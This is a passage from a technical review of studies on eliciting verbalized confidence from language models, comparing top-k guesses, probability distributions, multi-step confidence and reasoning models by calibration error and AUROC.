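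### Two explanations for lower confidence

Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology. They cite Lord, Lepper and Preston, who proposed "considering the opposite" in 1984 as a way to correct social judgements, for the claim that people are less overconfident if they consider alternative answers before they respond. Xiong and colleagues add that other possible answers have a normalizing effect, since all the answers have to share the available probability.

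Another possible explanation is that the format lowers the top probability whether or not the model weighs the alternatives. Suppose a model gives at least 0.1 to every guess it lists, because the prompt asked for guesses, and keeps the total near 1. With four guesses, the top guess can get at most about 0.7, even when the answer is obvious.

The two explanations predict the same fall in average confidence but different effects on discrimination. For example, a model might give 0.95 to both an easy question and a hard one when asked for a single guess. If asking for several guesses makes it weigh the alternatives, it finds none for the easy question and several for the hard one, so its confidence might move to 0.93 and 0.60. Right answers then tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones, and AUROC rises. If the format alone is responsible, both numbers drop to about 0.70 and AUROC does not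 change. In that case, as with the answer-free prompts described earlier, calibration improves only where the model was overconfident.

The layout of the reply also matters. If each probability directly follows its guess, the model writes the first number before listing any alternatives. The two-stage prompts described earlier collect all the guesses first, yet with four guesses they were mostly worse calibrated. This is evidence against the psychological explanation, but weak evidence because the two-stage template was flawed.

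### Calibration with one, two and four guesses

The table extends the GPT-3.5 results given earlier to all five chat models that Tian and colleagues tested in 2023. Each cell gives the ECE of the one-stage prompt with one, two and four guesses, before any rescaling.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 → 0.050 → 0.054 | 0.234 → 0.132 → 0.065 | 0.389 → 0.361 → 0.203 |
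| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.025 → 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.140 → 0.056 | 0.350 → 0.315 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 → 0.046 → 0.075 | 0.265 → 0.207 → 0.151 | 0.440 → 0.450 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.049 → 0.072 | 0.204 → 0.134 → 0.048 | 0.345 → 0.359 → 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.071 → 0.060 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.153 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.340 → 0.231 |

On SciQ and TruthfulQA, where single-guess confidence was far from accuracy, asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE for every model. For Claude 2 on SciQ, ECE fell by about three quarters. On TriviaQA, where single-guess confidence was already close to accuracy, asking for four guesses raised ECE for GPT-4 and Claude 1.

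Going from two guesses to four had the most consistent effect in the table, lowering ECE in all ten comparisons on SciQ and TruthfulQA and raising it in all five on TriviaQA. The increases on TriviaQA are small, between 0.004 and 0.029, and some may be due to chance. But a format that lowers the top guess's probability further with each added guess would produce this pattern, so the calibration results fit the rival explanation well. They don't rule out that the models also weigh the alternatives.

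Selective-accuracy AUC depends on the order of the confidences, so it should mostly rise if the models use the alternatives to spot their own mistakes. Between one guess and four, it fell in nine of the fifteen comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. On TruthfulQA it fell for every model, for example from 0.545 to 0.455 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.573 to 0.473 for Claude 2. However, the measure also depends on accuracy, which the results tables do not include.

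### Does the ranking improve?

Xiong and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC separately. The table compares their plain prompt with the top-k prompt on GPT-3.5, both without step-by-step reasoning.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28% → 23% | 0.66 → 0.20 | 0.65 → 0.59 |
| Date calculations | 47% → 33% | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 66% → 61% | 0.26 → 0.14 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
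| Professional law | 46% → 42% | 0.44 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.59 |
| Business ethics | 67% → 67% | 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.55 → 0.73 |

Accuracy fell on four of the five datasets, so the lower ECE comes from lower stated confidence, not better answers. The drop in accuracy may also explain why selective-accuracy AUC can fall under a top-k prompt even if the ranking of answers by confidence doesn't get worse.

AUROC rose on four datasets, by 0.08 to 0.18. Another table in the paper gives 0.57 for the plain prompt on date calculations, which would make that gain larger. Lowering every confidence by the same amount could not produce these gains. For GPT-3.5, at least, the probabilities given to a list of guesses seem to contain information that a single confidence leaves out. Some of the improvement may come from the two prompts producing different answers.

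In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) repeated the comparison on models from 2025, asking for two guesses and for reasoning before the answer. GPT-4.1's AUROC on multiple-choice questions rose substantially, from 0.648 to 0.734. DeepSeek-V3's rose slightly on multiple-choice questions but fell from 0.712 to 0.671 on free-text questions. The AUROC of two Qwen3 models changed by about 0.01 or less. A top-k prompt lowers confidence much more reliably than it improves how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

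### A probability for every answer

Wang and colleagues extend the top-k prompt to a verbalized probability distribution, in which the model divides a total probability of 1 among all its candidate answers. For free-text questions, they prompt the model to reason step by step, propose fewer than five candidates and always include "None of the above", which covers every answer the model did not list. The reply ends with a machine-readable list of candidates and their probabilities, and the most probable candidate counts as the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the given options are the candidates.

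Similarly, people are less prone to false precision when they assign a probability to every interval in a range of values, according to Haran and colleagues (2010), whom Jhang cites.

The multiple-choice datasets were MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the medical exams MedQA and MedXpertQA. The free-text datasets were HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, which asks for diagnoses from case reports. Each cell shows the average results across datasets of that type for a single guess, two guesses and a distribution, in that order.

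| Model | ECE, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, free text | AUROC, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.425 → 0.393 → 0.202 | 0.658 → 0.655 → 0.670 | 0.630 → 0.570 → 0.331 | 0.645 → 0.640 → 0.681 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.313 → 0.302 → 0.171 | 0.656 → 0.645 → 0.680 | 0.519 → 0.477 → 0.274 | 0.626 → 0.634 → 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 → 0.178 → 0.136 | 0.648 → 0.734 → 0.760 | 0.277 → 0.186 → 0.100 | 0.679 → 0.705 → 0.718 |
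| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 → 0.195 → 0.143 | 0.689 → 0.707 → 0.733 | 0.285 → 0.242 → 0.094 | 0.712 → 0.671 → 0.731 |

The distribution had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC in every column for every model, while accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the single-guess prompt. The gains were smaller for GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before it answers. Its average ECE over the five datasets fell from 0.154 with one guess to 0.143 with two guesses and 0.104 with a distribution, while its AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.768 and 0.778.

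The averages obscure the pattern already seen on TriviaQA. Asking for a distribution helps most on hard questions and can worsen calibration on easy ones. MedQA is easy for strong models, and GPT-4.1 answers about 94% of its questions correctly. Asking for a distribution on MedQA raised ECE from 0.053 to 0.073 for GPT-4.1, from 0.029 to 0.096 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.042 to 0.081 for GPT-5 mini. On MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 gets about 40% right, its ECE fell from 0.564 to 0.290, though it remained heavily overconfident.

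Wang and colleagues also varied the number of guesses for Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro. ECE was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 with as many guesses as the question had options. AUROC fell from 0.772 with two guesses to 0.743 with four and 0.749 with one per option. They conclude that asking for more than two guesses adds little. Four guesses clearly helped in the 2023 results on SciQ and TruthfulQA, so this conclusion may apply only to a small model that reasons before it answers multiple-choice questions. Two guesses are a sensible starting point, and four are worth trying where a model is badly overconfident.

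### Which part of the distribution prompt helps

Removing the "None of the above" option from the prompt raised the ECE of Qwen3 4B on free-text questions from 0.331 to 0.501 and lowered its AUROC from 0.681 to 0.597. Without that option, the probabilities of the listed answers must sum to 1 even though the right answer may be missing, so the model gives them too much probability. The ECE of GPT-4.1, which listed the right answer more often, rose only from 0.100 to 0.126.

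When the prompt did not say that the confidences must sum to 1, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223 and its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.680. Wang and colleagues then divided each confidence in these replies by the total for its question. This lowered ECE to 0.109 and raised AUROC to 0.750, though the answers were the same. A fixed reduction for every question would not explain the higher AUROC, so the confidences given to the other options do help show which answers are wrong on these questions.

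On free-text questions, the same division improved GPT-4.1's calibration, lowering ECE from 0.175 to 0.125, but worsened its ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones, lowering AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674. Having the model make the probabilities add up to 1 itself gave a better balance, with an ECE of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.718.

Another test separates considering alternatives from giving them probabilities. Wang and colleagues tried a longer prompt from earlier work, with instructions to consider alternative approaches and list plausible uncertainties. GPT-4.1's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.301 with this prompt, 0.290 with the ordinary single-guess prompt and 0.170 with the prompt for a distribution. Calibration improved only when the model had to divide probability among the alternatives, which supports the normalization account of Xiong and colleagues better than the analogy with human psychology.

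In one published example, Qwen3 4B chose the same option in a question about advertising rules under all three prompts, but its confidence varied. It gave 0.98 when asked for a single guess, 0.95 when asked for two (the runner-up got 0.35) and 0.60 when asked for a distribution. In the distribution reply, the model called its choice "strongly correct" and found a flaw in every other option, but still gave the two nearest alternatives 0.15 and 0.10. Its first set of probabilities added up to 1.15, so it lowered those of the least likely options until the total was 1 and left the 0.60 unchanged. In this one reply, the 0.60 seems to result more from having to assign probabilities to the other options than from any doubt in the reasoning.

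Across many HotpotQA questions, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 4B tended to list more candidates and assign more probability to "None of the above" when their confidence in their top answer was low, although the trend was uneven. There is therefore evidence for both explanations. The format lowers confidence even when no doubt is warranted, but the alternatives also provide some real information about mistakes.

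### Combining several lists

A user who can afford several replies per question can combine their lists. Xiong and colleagues suspected that a model's ranking of two guesses is more reliable than the numbers it attaches to them. Their Pair-Rank method sends the same top-k prompt several times and uses only the order of the guesses. It looks for the set of answer probabilities, summing to 1, that best explains the orders observed. If answers u and v have probabilities P(u) and P(v), the model should list u before v with probability

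P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)).

With GPT-4 on six datasets, Pair-Rank had a mean ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 when the confidence was the share of replies that agreed on an answer. The mean AUROC was almost the same (0.676 and 0.669), so using the order of the guesses improved calibration but did little for discrimination.

Wang and colleagues sampled up to 16 replies per question on MMLU-Pro and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. This did worse than counting how often each answer appeared when each reply gave a single guess, but better when each reply gave a distribution over several guesses. With distributions, the method matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing method using just over a sixth of the computation. However, a distribution reply is longer than a single-guess reply, so it takes more computation if the user samples only once.

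### Five estimates of one probability

Jhang used a related format for a different task. The model reads a short description of a scene and judges how likely a statement about it is, for example after a further sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. The model gives one percentage in the direct version and five weighted estimates of that percentage in the weighted version, where the result is their weighted mean. All five estimates are of one probability, whereas a top-k prompt collects probabilities for competing answers.

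The study concerns scenarios rather than the correctness of the model's answers. Its materials show only whether the added sentence should raise or lower the probability, so it can't measure calibration. Jhang instead counted extreme values (at most 5% or at least 95%) and measured how many percentage points the model moved in the right direction after the added sentence. The table shows six of the fifteen model configurations tested in 2026, with the direct version first and the weighted version second.

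| Model | Extreme values | Movement in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% → 4.9% | 20.0 → 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6% → 4.3% | 18.6 → 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% → 4.2% | 17.6 → 15.3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% → 14.4% | 25.3 → 22.8 |
| gemini-3.8-flash (high effort) | 32.3% → 23.3% | 28.3 → 24.6 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 24.0% → 17.5% | 22.0 → 22.5 |

Extreme values became rarer in all fifteen configurations. In the small models, the estimates also became much less responsive to evidence. OLMo-2's estimates moved about two thirds less and Qwen3 8B's more than 40% less, while the large models lost little or no responsiveness. Fewer extreme values are therefore not enough to show progress against overconfidence, because in the small models much of the reduction came with a loss of information.

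The weights kept some of that information. In fourteen of the fifteen configurations, all except OLMo-2, the estimate with the largest weight moved most in the right direction, followed by the weighted mean and then the plain average of the five. For gpt-oss-120b, the plain average lost 5.9 points compared with the direct version, the weighted mean lost 2.3, and the top-weighted estimate gained 1.7, although that gain could be due to chance.

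### Where these prompts fail

Small models often break the format. Only 22% to 29% of OLMo-2's replies had five weights that summed to roughly 1, compared with every reply from the large models in the table. Jhang's original parser could read only 58% of OLMo-2's first replies and 77% of Qwen3 8B's, so Jhang made it more tolerant during development. Discarding malformed replies biases a test if they are more common on hard questions, so a fair comparison reports how many were discarded. Correctly formatted replies can still be badly calibrated. Under the top-k prompt of Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3 got 16% of date calculations right with an ECE of 0.83, so it must have been highly confident in most of its wrong answers.

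On yes-or-no questions, the second guess adds no information, since a probability of 0.7 for "yes" already implies 0.3 for "no". If the prompt asks for four guesses, the model can only repeat itself or invent variants, because there are only two possible answers. With GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, a top-k prompt still improved both ECE and AUROC, but accuracy fell by about five points. It is simpler to ask for one probability for "yes" and one for "no" that sum to 1. The same applies to any multiple-choice question, where k should not exceed the number of options.

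Mathematics poses another difficulty because a derivation usually leads to one result, which leaves the model with no natural second candidate. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3 4B was right 73.4% of the time with a single guess, 68.4% with two guesses and 67.0% with a distribution. ECE rose from 0.239 with a single guess to 0.281 with two and 0.305 with a distribution. Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by training the model with a score that rewarded right answers and subtracted the squared error of its confidence. After training, the distribution prompt reached 74.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.205. For someone who can only change the prompt, a single guess is the safer choice in mathematics.

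Near-duplicate guesses make the confidence misleading. If a model lists "JFK" at 0.5 and "John F. Kennedy" at 0.3, the procedure returns 0.5, even though the model may have given that answer 0.8 in total. Adding the two is correct only if the model was dividing probability between them. A model that rates each guess separately might give 0.8 to both, which would sum to 1.6, so the program should merge the guesses and keep the higher number. The prompt can reduce the problem by requiring short answers that differ in meaning and probabilities that sum to 1. The second requirement makes it clearer that duplicates should be added.

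## Reasoning before stating confidence

A top-k prompt requires the model to list alternative answers but not to examine them. Reasoning step by step before stating confidence may lead the model to examine them, and may also expose a gap in its knowledge or a mistake in its work.

### Four procedures

- In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons before it answers. Xiong and colleagues tell it to "analyze step by step" and then give its answer and confidence.
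- The model can instead answer first, then reason about whether the answer is right, and only then state its confidence.
- The Multi-Step prompt of Xiong and colleagues makes the model break the problem into steps and state a confidence for each. The product of these numbers is the confidence in the answer.
- Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, write a long chain of thought before every reply because their developers trained them to. The prompt writer doesn't have to ask for this thinking, but can often switch it off or set its length.

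When a model reasons before stating its confidence, the confidence depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. This can make the confidence more or less accurate. If the model finds a good objection to its answer, its confidence should fall, but if it produces only arguments for a wrong answer, its confidence may rise.

### Multiplying the confidence in each step

For n steps with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the Multi-Step confidence is

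C = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

Multiplying the confidences of five steps, each 0.95, gives 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. This is the probability that all five steps are right if their errors are independent. They rarely are, since a model that misreads the question may get every step wrong for the same reason. The probability is 0.95 if the errors always occur together, and 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 if no two errors ever occur together. The product would be exact without independence if each number were the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, but the model is asked only for its confidence that "this step is correct".

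The product also assumes that any wrong step makes the answer wrong. But a model may correct the step later, or the step may not affect the answer, so the answer can be correct more often than every step is correct. The product also depends on how many steps the model divides the problem into. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, even if they contain the same work as the original five.

### Results from 2023

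Tian and colleagues tested three ways of adding a chain of thought on GPT-3.5. The model reasoned before answering in a one-stage prompt, before answering in a two-stage prompt, or after answering but before stating its confidence. None of the three consistently improved calibration on factual questions.

In the paper, the two-stage prompt with reasoning had an ECE of 0.110 on TriviaQA, 0.323 on SciQ and 0.419 on TruthfulQA, only 0.012 to 0.021 lower than the two-stage prompt without reasoning. The one-stage prompt without reasoning still did better on all three datasets. After temperature scaling, the version with reasoning had the higher ECE and Brier score on all three.

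The reasoning in this test was very short, because the template asks for a one-sentence explanation. The result therefore says little about longer reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues found large reductions in ECE on other kinds of questions. The table shows GPT-3.5's results with the plain prompt, a chain of thought and the Multi-Step prompt, in that order.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
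| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28% → 80% → 76% | 0.66 → 0.10 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.55 → 0.60 |
| Date calculations | 47% → 73% → 64% | 0.48 → 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.65 → 0.57 → 0.72 |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 66% → 68% → 69% | 0.26 → 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.53 → 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Professional law | 46% → 52% → 50% | 0.44 → 0.37 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% → 62% | 0.23 → 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.55 → 0.56 → 0.60 |

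When a chain of thought changed accuracy, ECE changed by about the same amount in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 52 points and ECE fell by 56. On business ethics, accuracy fell by 6 points and ECE rose by 7. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is between 89% and 96% on every dataset, with or without reasoning, so the model solved more problems but was about as confident as before. Its mean AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55, so reasoning did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

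The extreme case is GPT-4 on GSM8K. With the plain prompt, its ECE was 0.31 but its AUROC was 0.81. With a chain of thought, it gave every answer 100% confidence, which produced the misleadingly low ECE of 0.064 mentioned earlier. Its AUROC must have dropped to 0.5, so its confidence no longer helps a user find the wrong answers. The older GPT-3 also gave nearly 100% to almost every answer after reasoning, and its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51 on all five datasets.

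The two studies' findings are compatible, because reasoning often raises accuracy on calculations but does little for questions such as who wrote a certain book, where the model either recalls the answer or doesn't. Tian and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions hold beyond factual recall.

Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, the Multi-Step prompt lowered ECE on StrategyQA, law and ethics, where GPT-3.5 was still clearly overconfident. But it doubled ECE on GSM8K, where the ordinary chain of thought had already brought it down to 0.10. These results are consistent with multiplication lowering confidence whether or not it was too high. Discrimination also improved somewhat, with a mean AUROC of 0.60, but most of the gain came from date calculations.

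Fact-and-Reflection prompting, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model first generate facts relevant to the question, then reason from them to reach an answer.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary models

Newer evidence is more favourable to reasoning, at least when the reasoning is long. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Using the same prompt, they instructed every model to reason its way to an answer, then evaluate its confidence step by step, and finally choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Both groups reasoned, but only the reasoning models had been trained to do so at length.

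The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of them, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The factual sets are the most useful for comparing ordinary and reasoning models because both kinds have similar accuracy on them, which largely removes the confound that affects the 2023 results. The table shows the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second.

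| Models | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 0.129 → 0.063 | 0.769 → 0.807 | 0.297 → 0.226 | 0.720 → 0.757 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
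| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 | 0.403 → 0.226 | 0.572 → 0.757 |

The reasoning models did better on both measures in every row. GLM-Z1 answered 7% fewer NonambigQA questions correctly than GLM-4, so higher accuracy can't explain its better results there. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 placed more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels, while R1-Distill used a wider range. But R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which is partly why its ECE is much higher on NonambigQA, where it got only half the questions right.

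Yoon and colleagues count 33 of 36 comparisons in which the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure. However, their tables give identical results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on, to three decimal places on all six sets. Two different models would not produce this by chance, so one model's results are probably a copying error. Without them, the count is 27 of 30, which is still strong. The error matters more if the copied figures are Qwen3's, because the study is then missing its cleanest test, the only comparison in which the same model answers with thinking switched on and off.

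The benefit was smaller for discrimination on hard questions that require specialist knowledge. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, AUROC was 0.52 to 0.57 for the ordinary models and 0.54 to 0.59 for the reasoning models, so neither group separated right answers from wrong ones well.

The three exceptions, all in AUROC, arose because the answer options could reveal an ordinary model's mistakes. When the model's own result was not among the options, it chose the nearest one and stated 85% confidence instead of its usual 95%. The lower confidence in these cases raised its AUROC.

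Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four commercial or larger models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (science exams), five MMLU subjects, StrategyQA, SimpleQA and GPQA (science questions that experts find difficult). The models typically stated confidence above 85%, even when their answers were wrong. This confidence was justified on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where all four answered over 90% of questions correctly, but far too high on SimpleQA, where they all scored below 40%.

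Mei and colleagues also correlated accuracy with ECE across the datasets. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its ECE falls by as much as its accuracy rises, as long as its accuracy stays below 90%, so the correlation is −1. Gemini's correlation was −1, and those of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini were close to it. Claude's was −0.69, which suggests that its confidence adapted somewhat to the difficulty of the questions.

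These results don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, because reasoning models can be better calibrated than ordinary ones and still be badly overconfident on hard questions. Mei and colleagues did not test ordinary models for comparison, and they report no AUROC.

### Does a prompt to reason still help?

Mei and colleagues gave their four models a basic prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence, a chain-of-thought prompt that added "analyze step by step", a Multi-Step prompt that asked for confidence in each step, and a prompt that asked for five guesses. On average, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration. Neither the chain-of-thought prompt nor the Multi-Step prompt did clearly better than the basic one, probably because these models reason without being asked to. The main exception was Claude, which was less accurate and worse calibrated when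 it had to give five guesses.

For ordinary models, Yoon and colleagues found that the style of the reasoning mattered. They put three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning on other trivia questions into the prompt to show the model how to consider alternatives and recheck its work. The table shows results with and without these examples.

| Model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
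|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 | 0.309 → 0.269 | 0.658 → 0.696 |
| GLM-4 | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 | 0.338 → 0.126 | 0.573 → 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 | 0.326 → 0.279 | 0.670 → 0.759 |

Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, so these gains are not a by-product of better answers. But they are probably overstated, because the baselines are mostly worse than the same models' results in the main comparison. For example, Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA was 0.720 in that comparison, higher than the 0.696 it reached with the examples. GLM-4 improves clearly over either baseline. Of the prompt changes covered here, adding the examples is the most promising for a model without built-in thinking.

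### Cutting the reasoning short or removing parts of it

Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at every 10% of their reasoning, from 0% to 100%, and made them give an answer and a confidence each time, to see when calibration improves. On the two factual datasets, the reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as they reasoned further, but the ordinary models showed no such trend. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best with no reasoning, in line with what Tian and colleagues found on factual questions.

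The researchers then edited R1-Distill's reasoning and had the model state its confidence again. GPT-4.1 made the harder edits. In a check of 100 examples of each type of edit, over 90% were as intended.

| Reasoning the model was given | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the part about its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
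| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most. With only the steps that supported the answer, ECE was about as high as with no reasoning. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives is what makes the confidence accurate. A simpler possible explanation is that the edit removed every argument against the answer, and a model that bases its confidence on the remaining one-sided text will be overconfident whether or not the missing objections were good.

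The AUROC figures fit this second reading fairly well. Reasoning without alternatives still gave a much better ranking than no reasoning, and only a slightly worse one than the full text. Deleting expressions of doubt raised AUROC. The model then stated almost only 95% or 65% confidence on TriviaQA, but its answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% generally wrong. The hedging phrases seem to have lowered the model's confidence overall while making it less useful for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

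*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a broadly similar result from 15,282 reasoning texts by 15 models. Training for longer thinking makes models acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often have either no association with correctness or a negative one. Expressed doubt helps a reader identify wrong answers when the association is negative, but not when there is none. Visible hesitation in a model's reasoning is therefore not a substitute for a tested confidence score.

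### Longer thinking

Many reasoning models let the user set how long they think. Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high settings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On average, more thinking improved accuracy and calibration, but the effect depended on the questions. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. More thinking can help a model work out the scientific problems in GPQA, but it can't supply the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests if the model never learned them.

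Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Since accuracy on these is zero, ECE equals the average confidence. It rose from the low to the high setting by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude, so more thinking made the models more confident on questions they still got wrong. This would matter less if their confidence in right answers also rose, preserving the ranking of right answers over wrong ones, but Mei and colleagues did not measure this.

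An example in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows how this can happen. At a low reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b produced a few possible answers to a factual question but did not settle on one. With longer thinking, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. The study also finds that, with longer thinking, wrong answers tend to appear earlier in the reasoning and recur more often, so the model's confidence may come from repetition rather than evidence.

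The largest reported increase in overconfidence comes from a different task, judging how confident experts were in scientific statements. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated experts' confidence in statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change by 6% with no thinking and by 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On assessments by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. These results are only indirect evidence because they don't measure the model's confidence in its own answers.

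Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model commits to an early guess and then produces text that agrees with it. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment can't support it because it uses 47 trick questions and varies the length of reasoning for only one small model. The paper also reports an ECE of 0.015 at the longest setting and a gap of more than 0.25 between average confidence and accuracy at every setting. These figures can't both be right, because ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

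When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of a model's finished reasoning to make it continue, calibration did not necessarily improve either. This is consistent with their finding that confidence improves as the reasoning unfolds, because in that test the models were still working towards a conclusion they would have reached on their own.

### Reasoning about the uncertainty itself

A prompt can also instruct the model to reason about how sure it should be. In the experiment with edited reasoning, including this reasoning raised AUROC slightly, by 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on NonambigQA. ECE improved on TriviaQA but got slightly worse on NonambigQA. R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely reasoned about their confidence even when prompted to, so the researchers had to insert an opening sentence into the models' thinking. Users of commercial models usually can't do this through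 the normal interface.

Mei and colleagues moved this reasoning to a second session. A fresh copy of the model received the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer, and stated its confidence in that answer without proposing a new one. They compared three instructions:

- The neutral version told the model to think about the reasoning and state its confidence.
- The critical version told it to "identify the flaws in the reasoning trace" first.
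- The third version was also critical but left out the confidence from the first session.

The neutral version slightly raised average ECE across GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The two critical versions lowered it, with the largest drop on SimpleQA, although the third version raised it slightly on StrategyQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

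Asking a model to find flaws in its answer implies that there are some, so it may lower confidence in right answers too. That would explain why the instruction worked best on SimpleQA, where most answers were wrong. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it can't show whether the models found real mistakes or simply stated lower confidence overall.

Some providers don't reveal their models' internal reasoning, so Mei and colleagues asked those models to include their reasoning in the reply. The explanation a model writes there may differ from the reasoning that produced its answer.

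### What to change in a prompt

With a reasoning model, the prompt can ask for the answer and then the confidence, since telling it to think step by step adds little. Varying the thinking setting is more useful. A higher setting is worthwhile on problems where it raises accuracy. For questions about obscure facts, a lower setting may give less inflated confidence with nearly as many right answers. Mei and colleagues also found that models broke the required format more often at higher settings, especially on scientific questions, so a program that reads the replies should count format failures at each setting.

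A one-line request for reasoning mainly helps an ordinary model answer problems that need several steps. For improving confidence on factual questions, there is more evidence for including a few worked examples that weigh alternatives. The best evidence comes from three open models of about 32 billion parameters, so anyone using a different model should compare AUROC with and without the examples before paying for the longer replies.

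## The wording of the request, added instructions and examples

Prompts with the same number of turns and guesses, and the same place for reasoning, can still describe the confidence number they ask for in different words. Yang and colleagues tested such differences in 2024. They compared small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Gemma 1.1, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5) with a group of large models, made up of the open models with at least 32 billion parameters and three OpenAI models.

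### "Confidence score" or "probability"

The table shows the main changes they made to the text of the request.

| What changes | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the number | "a confidence score in percentage which measures how confident you are" | "the probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that your answer is correct" |
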